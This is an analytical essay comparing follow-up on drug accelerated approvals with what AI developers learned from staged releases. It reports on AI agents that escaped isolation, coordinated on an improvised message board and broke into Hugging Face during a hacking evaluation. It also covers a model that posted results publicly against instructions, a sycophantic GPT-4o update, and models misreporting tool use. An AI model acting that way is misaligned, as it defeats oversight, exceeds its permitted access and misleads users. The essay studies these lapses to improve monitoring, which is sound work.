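Japan's health ministry issued its first dedicated guidance on the conditional approval scheme in March 2024, including advice on planning the later test of effectiveness. This counts as learning in the rules, though it came ten years after the scheme began. The HeartSheet researchers had meanwhile moved on to a related treatment made from reprogrammed stem cells. They tested it in eight patients and announced in 2023 that they would seek another conditional approval.

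### Making payment depend on evidence

Drug companies have little financial reason to hurry a confirmatory trial if doctors prescribe the drug just as readily without it. Precision Medicine Online reported that Parikh and colleagues found that, across 29 cancer indications, prescribing rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval but by only one point after conversion to regular approval. An insurer could change this by refusing to pay, or paying less, until the company produces the evidence.

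The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm based on its effect on amyloid. In 2022, Medicare announced that it would pay for the drug only for patients in certain clinical trials, an approach called coverage with evidence development. The policy applied to all Alzheimer's antibodies that remove amyloid, because Medicare doubted that clearing the protein reliably slowed the disease.

The policy helped keep Aduhelm's use low, but it did not produce the missing evidence. Poor sales probably gave Biogen little reason to continue the confirmatory trial, which it ended early. A payer that cuts off revenue protects patients and taxpayers from a doubtful drug, but it may also remove the company's reason to find out whether the drug works.

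The FDA gave early approval to lecanemab, another amyloid antibody, in January 2023. It converted this to full approval later that year, after a trial confirmed that the drug modestly slowed patients' decline. The trial was already well advanced when Medicare announced its policy, so the policy did not prompt it. We can say only that lecanemab's makers had more to gain from conversion than makers of cancer drugs usually do.

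Critics objected that Medicare, which normally pays for drugs the FDA has approved, had broken with precedent by demanding clinical data that the FDA had not required before approval. If each agency sets its own standard, a company can meet the FDA's and still be unable to sell to most elderly patients. But the agencies have different jobs. The FDA had decided that Aduhelm was reasonably likely to help, which does not obviously settle whether Medicare should pay for it on behalf of millions of people.

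The objection about access is harder to answer. Patients who live far from a trial hospital, or who are too ill to join a trial, lose a drug that wealthier patients can buy. Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that manufacturers and patients regard such limits as unfair barriers to drugs the FDA had approved early so that people could have them. Nevertheless, most people who submitted comments in the Aduhelm case sided with Medicare. *A review of public comments* found, as the agency had, that most of the comments considered the evidence of benefit inadequate.

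A milder version would be to pay a lower price until the benefit is confirmed. Benjamin Rome, a drug policy researcher, called this "a reasonable idea" in an interview quoted by Craven. It would keep the drug available and reward the company for finishing the trial. But a company with a poor drug would prefer a low price to none, so it would still have reason to delay the trial.

### Reviewing old approvals in public

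The FDA's cancer centre started Project Confirm in 2021, soon after it began its industry-wide review of dangling approvals. The project's public lists show which companies have kept unconfirmed indications and for how long.

At a hearing in April 2021, the centre asked its outside advisers about six indications whose trials had not confirmed a benefit. The advisers recommended withdrawing only two. Companies later withdrew four of the six, including the breast and bladder cancer indications of atezolizumab, which the advisers had voted to keep. Having to defend each drug in public while the FDA questioned whether its approval should continue therefore seems to have mattered more than the advisers' votes.

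The burst of withdrawals of cancer indications that began in 2020 is consistent with this having made a difference. Most came before Congress provided the faster procedure, and some involved very old indications, which suggests that someone had started working through a backlog.

It is still a before-and-after comparison. Accelerated approvals for cancer rose sharply from 2013, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, so more failures would have reached the FDA around 2020 whoever was in charge. But more failures would not explain why old approvals ended at the same time as new ones. Of the five conditions, this one has the best evidence that it changed how a regulator responded to bad results.

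### How much faster withdrawals became

*Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared cancer approvals from 1992 to 2013 with those from 2014 to 2024. The typical time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years, and the median time to full approval fell from 4.3 to 2.3 years.

Part of this improvement arises because the count stopped before some of the recently approved drugs had been withdrawn. Suppose the FDA approved ten drugs in 2000 and ten in 2020, and that it withdraws five from each group after two years and the other five after ten. The agency has become no faster. But a researcher looking in 2024 would find all ten withdrawals from the 2000 group, after an average of six years, and only five from the 2020 group, after an average of two, because the other five drugs would still be on sale.

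In the European study, 12 of the 26 medicines had converted or gone by March 2025, after a median of 2.6 years. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method to include the medicines still waiting, and found a median of 4.5 years. Each time a medicine is resolved, the method divides by the number still under observation, so a medicine that has gone four years without an answer counts as a wait of at least four years. Leaving out the unresolved medicines made the wait look about 40 percent shorter, though the 4.5-year estimate is rough because only five medicines were still under observation by then.

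The same problem affects the American totals. Of the 344 accelerated approvals the FDA granted for all diseases through 2024, 110 were unresolved. It had granted 87 of those within the previous five years, and the other 23 had waited longer. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the programme, takes the large share of recent approvals as a sign that most of the unresolved cases are progressing as expected. They may be, but slow cases among the recent approvals have not had time to show up.

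So the fall from 9.5 to 3.2 years overstates the change, though some of it is real. An early cut-off can leave out slow withdrawals, but it doesn't explain the 25 that took place from 2020 to 2024. The improvement in conversion is less certain, because Liu and colleagues' figures show conversion becoming slower between the approvals of 2013 and those of 2017. That slowdown is consistent with an overall improvement if the 2013 approvals converted unusually quickly, since even the 2017 ones converted faster than the median for the older approvals.

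### Whether cancer drugs were simply easier to follow up

Follow-up work on cancer drugs may have improved because the science improved. Many newer drugs are aimed at a particular genetic fault in the tumour, doctors have measured tumour shrinkage for decades, and cancer hospitals are used to running trials together. If these factors caused the improvement, rather than the FDA's rules, copying those rules elsewhere would achieve little.

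There is good evidence that the drugs themselves matter. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 133 indications that had converted or been withdrawn by August 2024, using a statistical model to compare drugs while holding several other factors constant.

Drugs aimed at a genetic fault had about a quarter the odds of being withdrawn (odds ratio 0.26), as did drugs the FDA had designated a "breakthrough" because early results looked much better than existing treatment. If 30 percent of otherwise similar drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 0.26 would mean that about 10 percent of these were. Drugs with low scores for benefit in the original trial had 4.6 times the odds of withdrawal, but this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 1.5 to 14.3) because the study included only 31 withdrawals.

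Withdrawals were also less common when a trial was under way at approval, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing many factors. If the association is real, it may simply reflect missing data. Companies gave up nine of the 31 indications because they had no confirmatory data, and a company that hasn't started its trial by approval is more likely to end up without any.

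Better drugs can explain why more approvals converted, and sooner, but they can't easily explain a burst of withdrawals, since better drugs should fail less often. Better trial networks would produce bad results sooner, but a regulator could still ignore those results, as the FDA did for about three years after pembrolizumab's failed trial in stomach cancer. Science and drug quality therefore probably explain much of the improvement in the first two steps of the follow-up chain, and the FDA's review probably explains much of the improvement in the third.

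Comparing cancer with other diseases would be a fairer test, because the same laws apply to all of them. Friends of Cancer Research found that drugs in every disease category converted within a median of four years, but that withdrawals took much longer in some other categories than the 3.8 years typical for cancer. This fits both the view that cancer's dedicated unit mattered and the group's own explanation that companies struggle to recruit patients for trials in rare diseases. We can't separate the two explanations with these figures, because cancer has both the dedicated unit and the most experience.

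China set up its own conditional approval programme for drugs in 2018, according to *Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Conditional Approval* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares the Chinese and American records for cancer drugs approved on single-arm trials, up to August 2025.

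| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals on single-arm trials | 161 | 105 |
| Converted | 71 (44%) | 25 (24%) |
| Withdrawn | 23 (14%) | 2 (2%) |
| Still awaiting confirmation | 67 (42%) | 78 (74%) |
| Overdue, among those still waiting | 18 (27%) | 4 (5%) |
| Median time to conversion | 2.9 years | 2.3 years |
| Regulator named the endpoint for the required trial | 74% | 3% |

China's results are hard to compare with America's because most Chinese approvals date from 2020 or later. The longest completed case took 4.3 years in China and 17.6 in the United States. China seems to have had faster conversions and fewer late trials while telling companies much less about what to do, but many deadlines had not arrived, since the regulator had given companies three to five years to report in nearly three-quarters of the cases with published conditions. China's low withdrawal rate is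 just as hard to interpret.

The drugs also differed. Among 38 uses that both countries approved early, the Chinese approval came three years later on average. By then, many of the drugs had already been shown to work abroad, so a quick conversion is unsurprising. The FDA had withdrawn approval for four of the 38 uses and the Chinese regulator for one, so at least three uses withdrawn in the United States were still approved in China. This comparison can't yet show whether naming the endpoint in advance makes a difference, but it may in a few years.

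### What the FDA declined to change

After Aduhelm, the health department's inspector general also examined how the FDA grants accelerated approval. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) reviewed the agency's files on 24 approvals and found problems with three: Aduhelm, Exondys 51 and Makena. FDA reviewers or outside advisers had objected to all three. For Aduhelm and Exondys 51, the agency had also relied on analyses that were not in each company's original plan.

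The investigators chose ten of the 24 drugs because interviewees found them worrying, and all three problem cases were among those ten, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how often this happens. They chose the other 14 at random and found no such concerns. That is reassuring, but with only 14 drugs, the true rate could still be as high as about 19 percent.

The files also show how one doubtful decision can lead to others. Between 2019 and 2021 the FDA approved three more drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, citing its approval of Exondys 51. All three used the same surrogate and had similarly small effects on it. An FDA reviewer thought that one of them had not clearly met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. The Exondys 51 decision outlasted the people who made it and shaped the rules for later products, as institutional learning is supposed to, but the FDA was carrying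 forward an assumption nobody had confirmed.

One of the inspector general's two recommendations was that the FDA keep better records of its meetings with companies, and the FDA accepted it. The agency's file on Aduhelm documented five meetings with Biogen between July 2019 and July 2020, but congressional investigators counted at least 40 in that period.

The second recommendation concerned the accelerated approval council, a group of senior officials that FDORA had created to keep the FDA's decisions consistent. The council met twice in 2023 and published a one-page report. The inspector general wanted the FDA to specify when the council must advise on an application, and suggested requiring its advice when the agency's reviewers disagree, when outside advisers have serious concerns, and when a company relies on unplanned analyses.

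The FDA refused. It argued that officials from other parts of the agency would spend scarce time learning about each drug. It also wanted to keep them available to decide appeals about withdrawing a drug, since an official who has advised on the drug may be unable to do so. The head of the FDA's biologics centre had decided the appeal in the Pepaxto case. The agency offered instead to have the leaders of the relevant centre advise on difficult applications.

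The point about appeals is reasonable, but the inspector general had already suggested that only some council members need take part, which would leave the others free to hear appeals. The FDA's alternative of asking the drug centre's leaders for advice would have added no independent check in the cases that prompted the recommendation, because the head of the centre had herself overruled the staff on Exondys 51 and her successor supported accelerated approval for Aduhelm. The inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented on 18 May 2026, according to HHS OIG.

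### The evidence for each condition

The table rates how strong the evidence is that each rule improved follow-up. A low rating means the effect is unproven, not that the rule failed.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trial under way before approval | Conversion took 2.8 years with a trial under way and 5.6 without | Moderate: a correlation, but an earlier start should bring an earlier result |
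| Power to compel studies (2007) | Companies had fulfilled 35% of fiscal 2018 requirements after six to seven years | Weak: no fair comparison with the years before the law |
| Faster withdrawal procedure (2022) | One contest took 7 months; two earlier ones took 11 and 30 | Weak: a single case, with a drug no longer on sale |
| Approval that expires | Europe refused one of roughly 70 renewals; Japan ended HeartSheet after nine years | Weak: few failures to judge by, and regulators extended deadlines |
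| Payment tied to evidence | Few patients took Aduhelm, but its trial never finished | Weak to moderate for limiting use; none for producing evidence |
| Public review of old approvals | No cancer withdrawals in 2014–2019, then 25 in 2020–2024 | Moderate: a before-and-after comparison, while approvals were also rising |

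## What AI developers have learned from staged releases

The terms of an early drug approval suggest five questions about an AI release. Did the developer say in advance what it wanted to find out? Did anyone study it? Did the developer publish the result? Did it reverse the release if the result was bad? Did the developer change a requirement for later models? The last question matters most for AI, because iterative deployment is meant to make the next model safer.

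### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. The smallest had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest had 1.5 billion. OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the time between releases let the company analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also gave some outside partners full access to study the model before its public release.

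Six months into the staged release, with a version of 774 million parameters already out, OpenAI expected to release the full model within a few months. It said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the smaller version could change this plan. OpenAI thus identified in advance what evidence could affect its decision, but only loosely, because it didn't specify how much misuse would be too much.

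The partners found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of the report. This confirmed that people could misuse the model, but OpenAI found no malicious use. That is weak evidence of safety, because people could run the released versions on their own computers, and anyone using them for propaganda would have had no reason to announce it. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that misuse of downloadable models is hard to track.

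By then OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, and other developers had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule to give other developers a "test case" of a complete staged release. Holding back the last version can't have protected many people, so the final stage mostly served as practice in the procedure.

OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 if the staged release had revealed serious problems, because it had no control over downloaded copies. A staged release of a downloadable model can also be cut short. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service and planned to release the model itself later, but somebody leaked the model 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

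After GPT-2, developers more often limited access to their language models, and OpenAI initially offered GPT-3 only through an online service that it controlled. This kind of service may be the most useful result of the GPT-2 release, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But it also lets the company charge for each use, so OpenAI would have had good reason to set one up even if it had learned nothing about safety from GPT-2.

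### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of the problem. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much emphasis on short-term feedback from users. The programmer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". He welcomed the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

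According to the second account, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good before launch. The company had also run an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. No launch test measured flattery, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the experienced staff who try out each model by hand thought that it felt slightly off, but the company went with the users' response and later described this as "the wrong call".

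The A/B test was itself a stage of the release, and it helped OpenAI make the wrong decision. Users' approval is a surrogate measure that often goes along with a good answer, but people also approve of being flattered. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks helped weaken the training signal that had kept flattery in check. It then tested the update partly on the same kind of rating, so a larger A/B test would probably have made it more confident in the wrong decision. Confirmatory drug trials have the same problem when they measure tumour shrinkage a second time.

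OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about a day. The episode lasted about five days, compared with a median of 3.6 years for the cancer indications withdrawn from 2020 to 2024. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because excessive praise shows up within a conversation. OpenAI also gave up little by returning to a version it had been running the week before, whereas a drug company that withdraws its product may have nothing else to sell for that disease.

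It is less clear how much of the lesson required a release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a section against flattery. OpenAI therefore knew about the danger but had not turned the rule into a launch test, which would probably have caught the problem before release. OpenAI says it also learned how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That lesson could only have come from use, but conversations with the previous version could have provided it.

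OpenAI said it would change its launch process by adding tests for sycophancy and treating problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on testers' judgement even when the A/B results looked good. For some updates, volunteers would try an early "alpha" version first. These rules apply to later models, so they would count as learning at the deepest level if the company follows them. The most convincing evidence would be OpenAI holding back a popular update because a few testers disliked it, since it would be giving up the benefits of releasing it to keep its promise.

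### The long-running model and the Hugging Face break-in

In 2026, OpenAI paused its long-running model after limited use by staff exposed failures that tests had missed. This case fits the argument for iterative deployment better. Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions through longer tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole task. Checking one action at a time had not been enough, because steps that each look harmless can together lead to something the user would have refused.

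OpenAI tried the new safeguards on a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

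Limiting the AI model to staff did not keep all its effects inside the company. In one case, staff told the model to share its results only internally, but it posted them on a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The results concerned a faster way to train a small language model, so the leak did no significant harm. With a more dangerous discovery, the same mistake would have caused the irreversible harm represented by K in the earlier model.

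OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of several models' hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

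The break-in happened during testing, not during a staged release, but it shows whether OpenAI had applied what it learned from one persistent model to its work with other models. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

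| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the message board; they decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and starts repairs, which later clear the board |
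| 8 July | Evaluations have resumed, and agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | Agents gain control of Hugging Face servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it |
| 19 July | Another security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the break-in to its agents, and publishes its account of the long-running model |
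| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that staff had regained access to the long-running model "several weeks ago", so it had probably built the new monitor by the time it resumed the hacking evaluations in early July. OpenAI was also monitoring the written reasoning of its models in many training runs and in most of its staff's work with coding agents. It had applied the lesson to its staff's everyday use of AI, but it did not run these monitors on the evaluations that led to the break-in.

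OpenAI had good reason to remove the restrictions for the evaluation, which was meant to measure what the models could do. A filter that stops a model from hacking would have spoiled the measurement. But that doesn't explain why nobody was watching, since a monitor that only alerts staff would have left the models just as capable.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. In any case, staff had already seen the message board in late May and again on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. In the earlier formula, detection worked at least twice and the failure was in w, the chance that someone acts. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't know about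 the board or didn't appreciate what it meant. They repaired the weaknesses that the agents had exploited and let the evaluations start again.

OpenAI also said in its 20 July account that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access to the long-running model. This claim covered one model's use by staff, and it may well have been true. But that same day the company traced the break-in to its own agents, so anyone who relied on the claim to judge how well OpenAI controlled its persistent models would have been badly misled.

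OpenAI has since changed its rules to require monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For the most serious alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff would therefore need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. Miles Brundage had complained about where the burden of proof fell in the dispute over GPT-2, and Japan's expiring approvals similarly place it on the company.

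OpenAI also paused some training, put its largest planned training run on hold and delayed its next major model, Astra. So it did learn something at the deepest level, but only in response to an attack on another company, which followed two months of signs that OpenAI's staff had partly seen.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is the clearest case of a developer turning usage records into a test for later models. OpenAI introduced the method in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

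Suppose OpenAI wants to know how often a new model will lie about having used a tool. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove details that identify the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, judges whether it contains the lie. If it finds 10 lies in 100,000 replies, the researchers forecast the same rate for the released model. After the release, they use the same judge on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

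One study used a simulation to forecast how often AI models would misbehave, drawing on about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series and tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 it would have been about 15 or 7. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 comparisons where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual launch tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, did so in 7, about as many as guessing would.

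For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered in advance how they would judge the method and fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. The method included a change they had made after the model's release, so the test was blind, but OpenAI could not have used quite the same forecasts at launch. The researchers compared the simulation with the simplest forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its overall score was no better.

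Williams and colleagues note that the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before the release which rates will change, so a developer can't use the simulation only for those cases. But those are the cases that matter, because a forecast of no change never predicts that a new model will be worse.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between their replay system and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect replica, the largest error would have been about 2.5 times. They suspect one main cause and say they have since fixed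 it, though only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked. The method was better at detecting the behaviour. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, showed that the method would have revealed the problem before release.

The method still misses some dangers. The same model judges the replies before and after release, so if it overlooks a kind of deception, the forecast and the measured rate will agree but both will be wrong. The method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so even at one conversation each, a failure that rare would happen about 50 times a week.

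The people in the old conversations were also responding to the old model, so replaying their messages can't show how they would come to rely on a new one. Gans expects laboratory tests to miss this kind of harm. OpenAI mostly studied chat and left out business customers and conversations with attached files. A separate experiment on its employees' coding sessions suggests the method can work for agents if another model convincingly imitates the tools they use.

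The simulation strengthens the case for learning from use, because evidence from one release improves the test of the next. But a developer can find some problems in a new model without giving it to anyone, which weakens the case for releasing a model in order to learn about it. The researchers repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Across three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Much of the information was therefore available from conversations at least a year old, and outsiders could have used them to run a similar test.

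A forecast still has to be able to change a decision. OpenAI says the method has informed its launch decisions but doesn't name one. In the coding experiment, the forecast was that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish such forecasts in the documents that accompany a new model and later report how accurate they were. Developers would then commit to a specific question in advance, as drug companies do, although a forecast doesn't set the rate of misbehavior that would stop a release.

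### Anthropic's waiting periods

In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), said the pause would last until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (one of its most capable) for research into making AI more capable. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which means making models behave as intended (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

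During the pause on general release, Anthropic should be able to find out whether its filters can stop people from using a very capable model to do harm. The pause ends when the filters are good enough, whereas a company working to a fixed date can release a model before solving the problem. Outsiders could check the decision to end the pause only if they knew how good the filters had to be and who would judge them.

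The 14-day wait applies inside the company. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without effective human control, and one of his legislative proposals would limit the speed of such self-improvement. A model with an undetected fault could pass it on if it helped build its successor. The wait gives the company two weeks to discover the fault in the model's other work before it helps build a successor.

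The OpenAI cases suggest that a 14-day wait might be long enough for somebody to see a warning sign but too short for a large organisation to make sense of it. OpenAI recognised the flattery in GPT-4o within three days of completing the rollout. With the message board, staff first noticed about two weeks after the first message, and almost ten weeks passed before the company understood what its agents were doing. Amodei suggests a longer, legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Developers will learn little from either wait if nobody uses or studies the model during it.

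Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay in training, so it was a precaution rather than a lesson from an earlier release. It makes sense to improve security without waiting for an incident. The experiment with the 14-day wait could still produce learning if Anthropic reports what it found in those two weeks and adjusts the length of the wait accordingly.

### What developers disclose

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies, and they choose which cases to publish. A developer has much more reason to describe a pause that worked, as OpenAI did, than a warning it ignored without consequences or a release that taught it nothing. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious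 ones.

The published cases can show that developers sometimes learn from use and change their rules, but not how often, just as voluntary reports of a drug's side effects can't show how common those effects are. Nobody outside the companies knows how many releases produced a warning or how many warnings led to action.

OpenAI had the least control over the break-in case, since Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Outside investigators also had unusual access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, saw more than a thousand transcripts and took no payment. But OpenAI had asked them to look mainly at 7 to 13 July, and their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important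 to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

The evidence that staff missed the early warnings comes from OpenAI itself, and it is fairly credible because the company had nothing to gain by inventing it. OpenAI's description of the new rules deserves more caution. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report left out the company's instructions to the agents, which would help others judge how much the instructions contributed.

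*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes in the measures and the companies assessed. The 2025 index added measures, including some on usage data and monitoring, and covered several companies for the first time, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

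The low level of disclosure is harder to explain away. Developers revealed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Stanford HAI, the university institute that described the results, calls the whole industry opaque on these subjects. The last two matter most for iterative deployment, because a company that justifies a release by what it will learn from use, but doesn't report on use, is asking the public to trust that it is learning.

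Individual companies differed widely from the averages. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. American companies scored higher on average than others, partly because they said more about usage and its effects, but the two lowest-scoring companies were also American. A 2026 assessment by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI developers, is more favourable to the leading companies. It rates their progress as significant in sharing information about usage but only moderate in reporting incidents, and it rates the rest of the field's progress in reporting incidents as limited. This is a serious gap because incident reports would show most directly what went wrong after a release.

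AI developers have a mixed record of keeping their commitments, and there are too few cases to estimate a general rate. According to Stanford HAI, Google was significantly late in releasing two documents about its Gemini 2.5 model, and British lawmakers questioned the delay in light of its public promises. By contrast, OpenAI promised a technical report on the break-in on 21 July 2026 and published it five weeks later. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access, as it had committed to do earlier in the autumn. These promises were easy to check because each had a visible product. OpenAI's promise to let testers block a popular update is much harder to verify, since the public can't see a launch that never happened.

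### The cases side by side

The table applies the five questions to each case. "Announced" means that the evidence for a new rule is the company's own statement.

| Case | Question set in advance | Studied | Result published | Release reversed | Rule changed for later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Loosely: misuse or partners' findings could change the plan | Yes, by OpenAI and partners | Yes | No, and OpenAI could not recall downloaded copies | Partly: developers limited access more often, perhaps for other reasons too |
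| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No launch test covered flattery | Mostly after release | Yes, in two accounts | Yes, in about five days | Announced: bad behaviour can block a launch |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Only in general terms: staff used it under monitoring | Yes | Yes, by OpenAI alone | Yes, then restored with new safeguards | Yes for use by staff, but the monitoring did not cover the hacking evaluations |
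| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Only about hacking ability | Mostly afterwards, despite earlier warnings | Yes, by OpenAI and, for part of it, outsiders | Not a release; OpenAI stopped the evaluations | Announced: wider monitoring and a 30-minute rule for severe alerts |
| Deployment Simulation, 2026 | Yes: forecasts for 20 behaviours | Yes | Yes, including the failures | Not a release | A new pre-release test, but OpenAI names no launch that it changed |
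| Anthropic's waiting periods, 2026 | Partly: whether misuse filters are good enough | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Anthropic withheld general release | Announced: a 14-day wait for each new frontier model, as an experiment |

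## How AI differs from drugs, and who can require follow-up

An AI developer can learn some things from a release much faster than a drug company can. If a model runs on the developer's servers, people's conversations with it leave a record. Solaiman notes that this lets the developer watch for risky activity and cut off users who cause trouble. The developer can also estimate how common a failure is by checking a random sample of conversations, which the FDA can't do with its voluntary reports.

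An A/B test also gives the developer a randomised trial on its ordinary users. Suppose a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations with the old version and 15 with the new. By the formula given earlier for deaths, detecting the increase takes about 190 failures, which means about 1.5 million conversations split evenly between the versions. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million users in April 2025 had only one conversation a week, OpenAI could have collected that many in about a day by comparing two groups, each with 1 percent of users. In the painkiller example, detecting an equal increase in heart attacks took about 15,000 people and a year.

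If the result is bad, the developer can change a hosted model's instructions within hours or bring back the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The developer can often repair the fault and keep the rest of the model. A drug company can't repair a molecule, so it can only warn people, restrict who takes the drug, or stop selling it.

These advantages are large for faults that show up in the conversation but much smaller for effects on people's lives, because the record stops when the user closes the window. Insurance records show whether a patient later had a heart attack, but a chat log doesn't show whether someone followed bad medical advice or a pupil failed an exam.

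### Studying a model that has already gone

Vioxx was the same pill in 2004 as in 1999, so each new study added to the evidence about one product. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study of what AI regulators could borrow from drug regulation, contrasts drugs, which stay fixed, with AI systems that keep changing after release. Developers can change a model quickly, which helps them fix it but makes it hard to study for long.

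Suppose researchers spend a nine-month school year finding out whether pupils who use model A learn less. The developer releases a new model every three months and needs three months to put a finding into practice.

| Month | Model released | What the developer knows from the study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Nothing: the study begins |
| 3 | B | Nothing |
| 6 | C | Nothing |
| 9 | D | The result has just arrived, too late to change D |
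| 12 | E | Enough to change the model |

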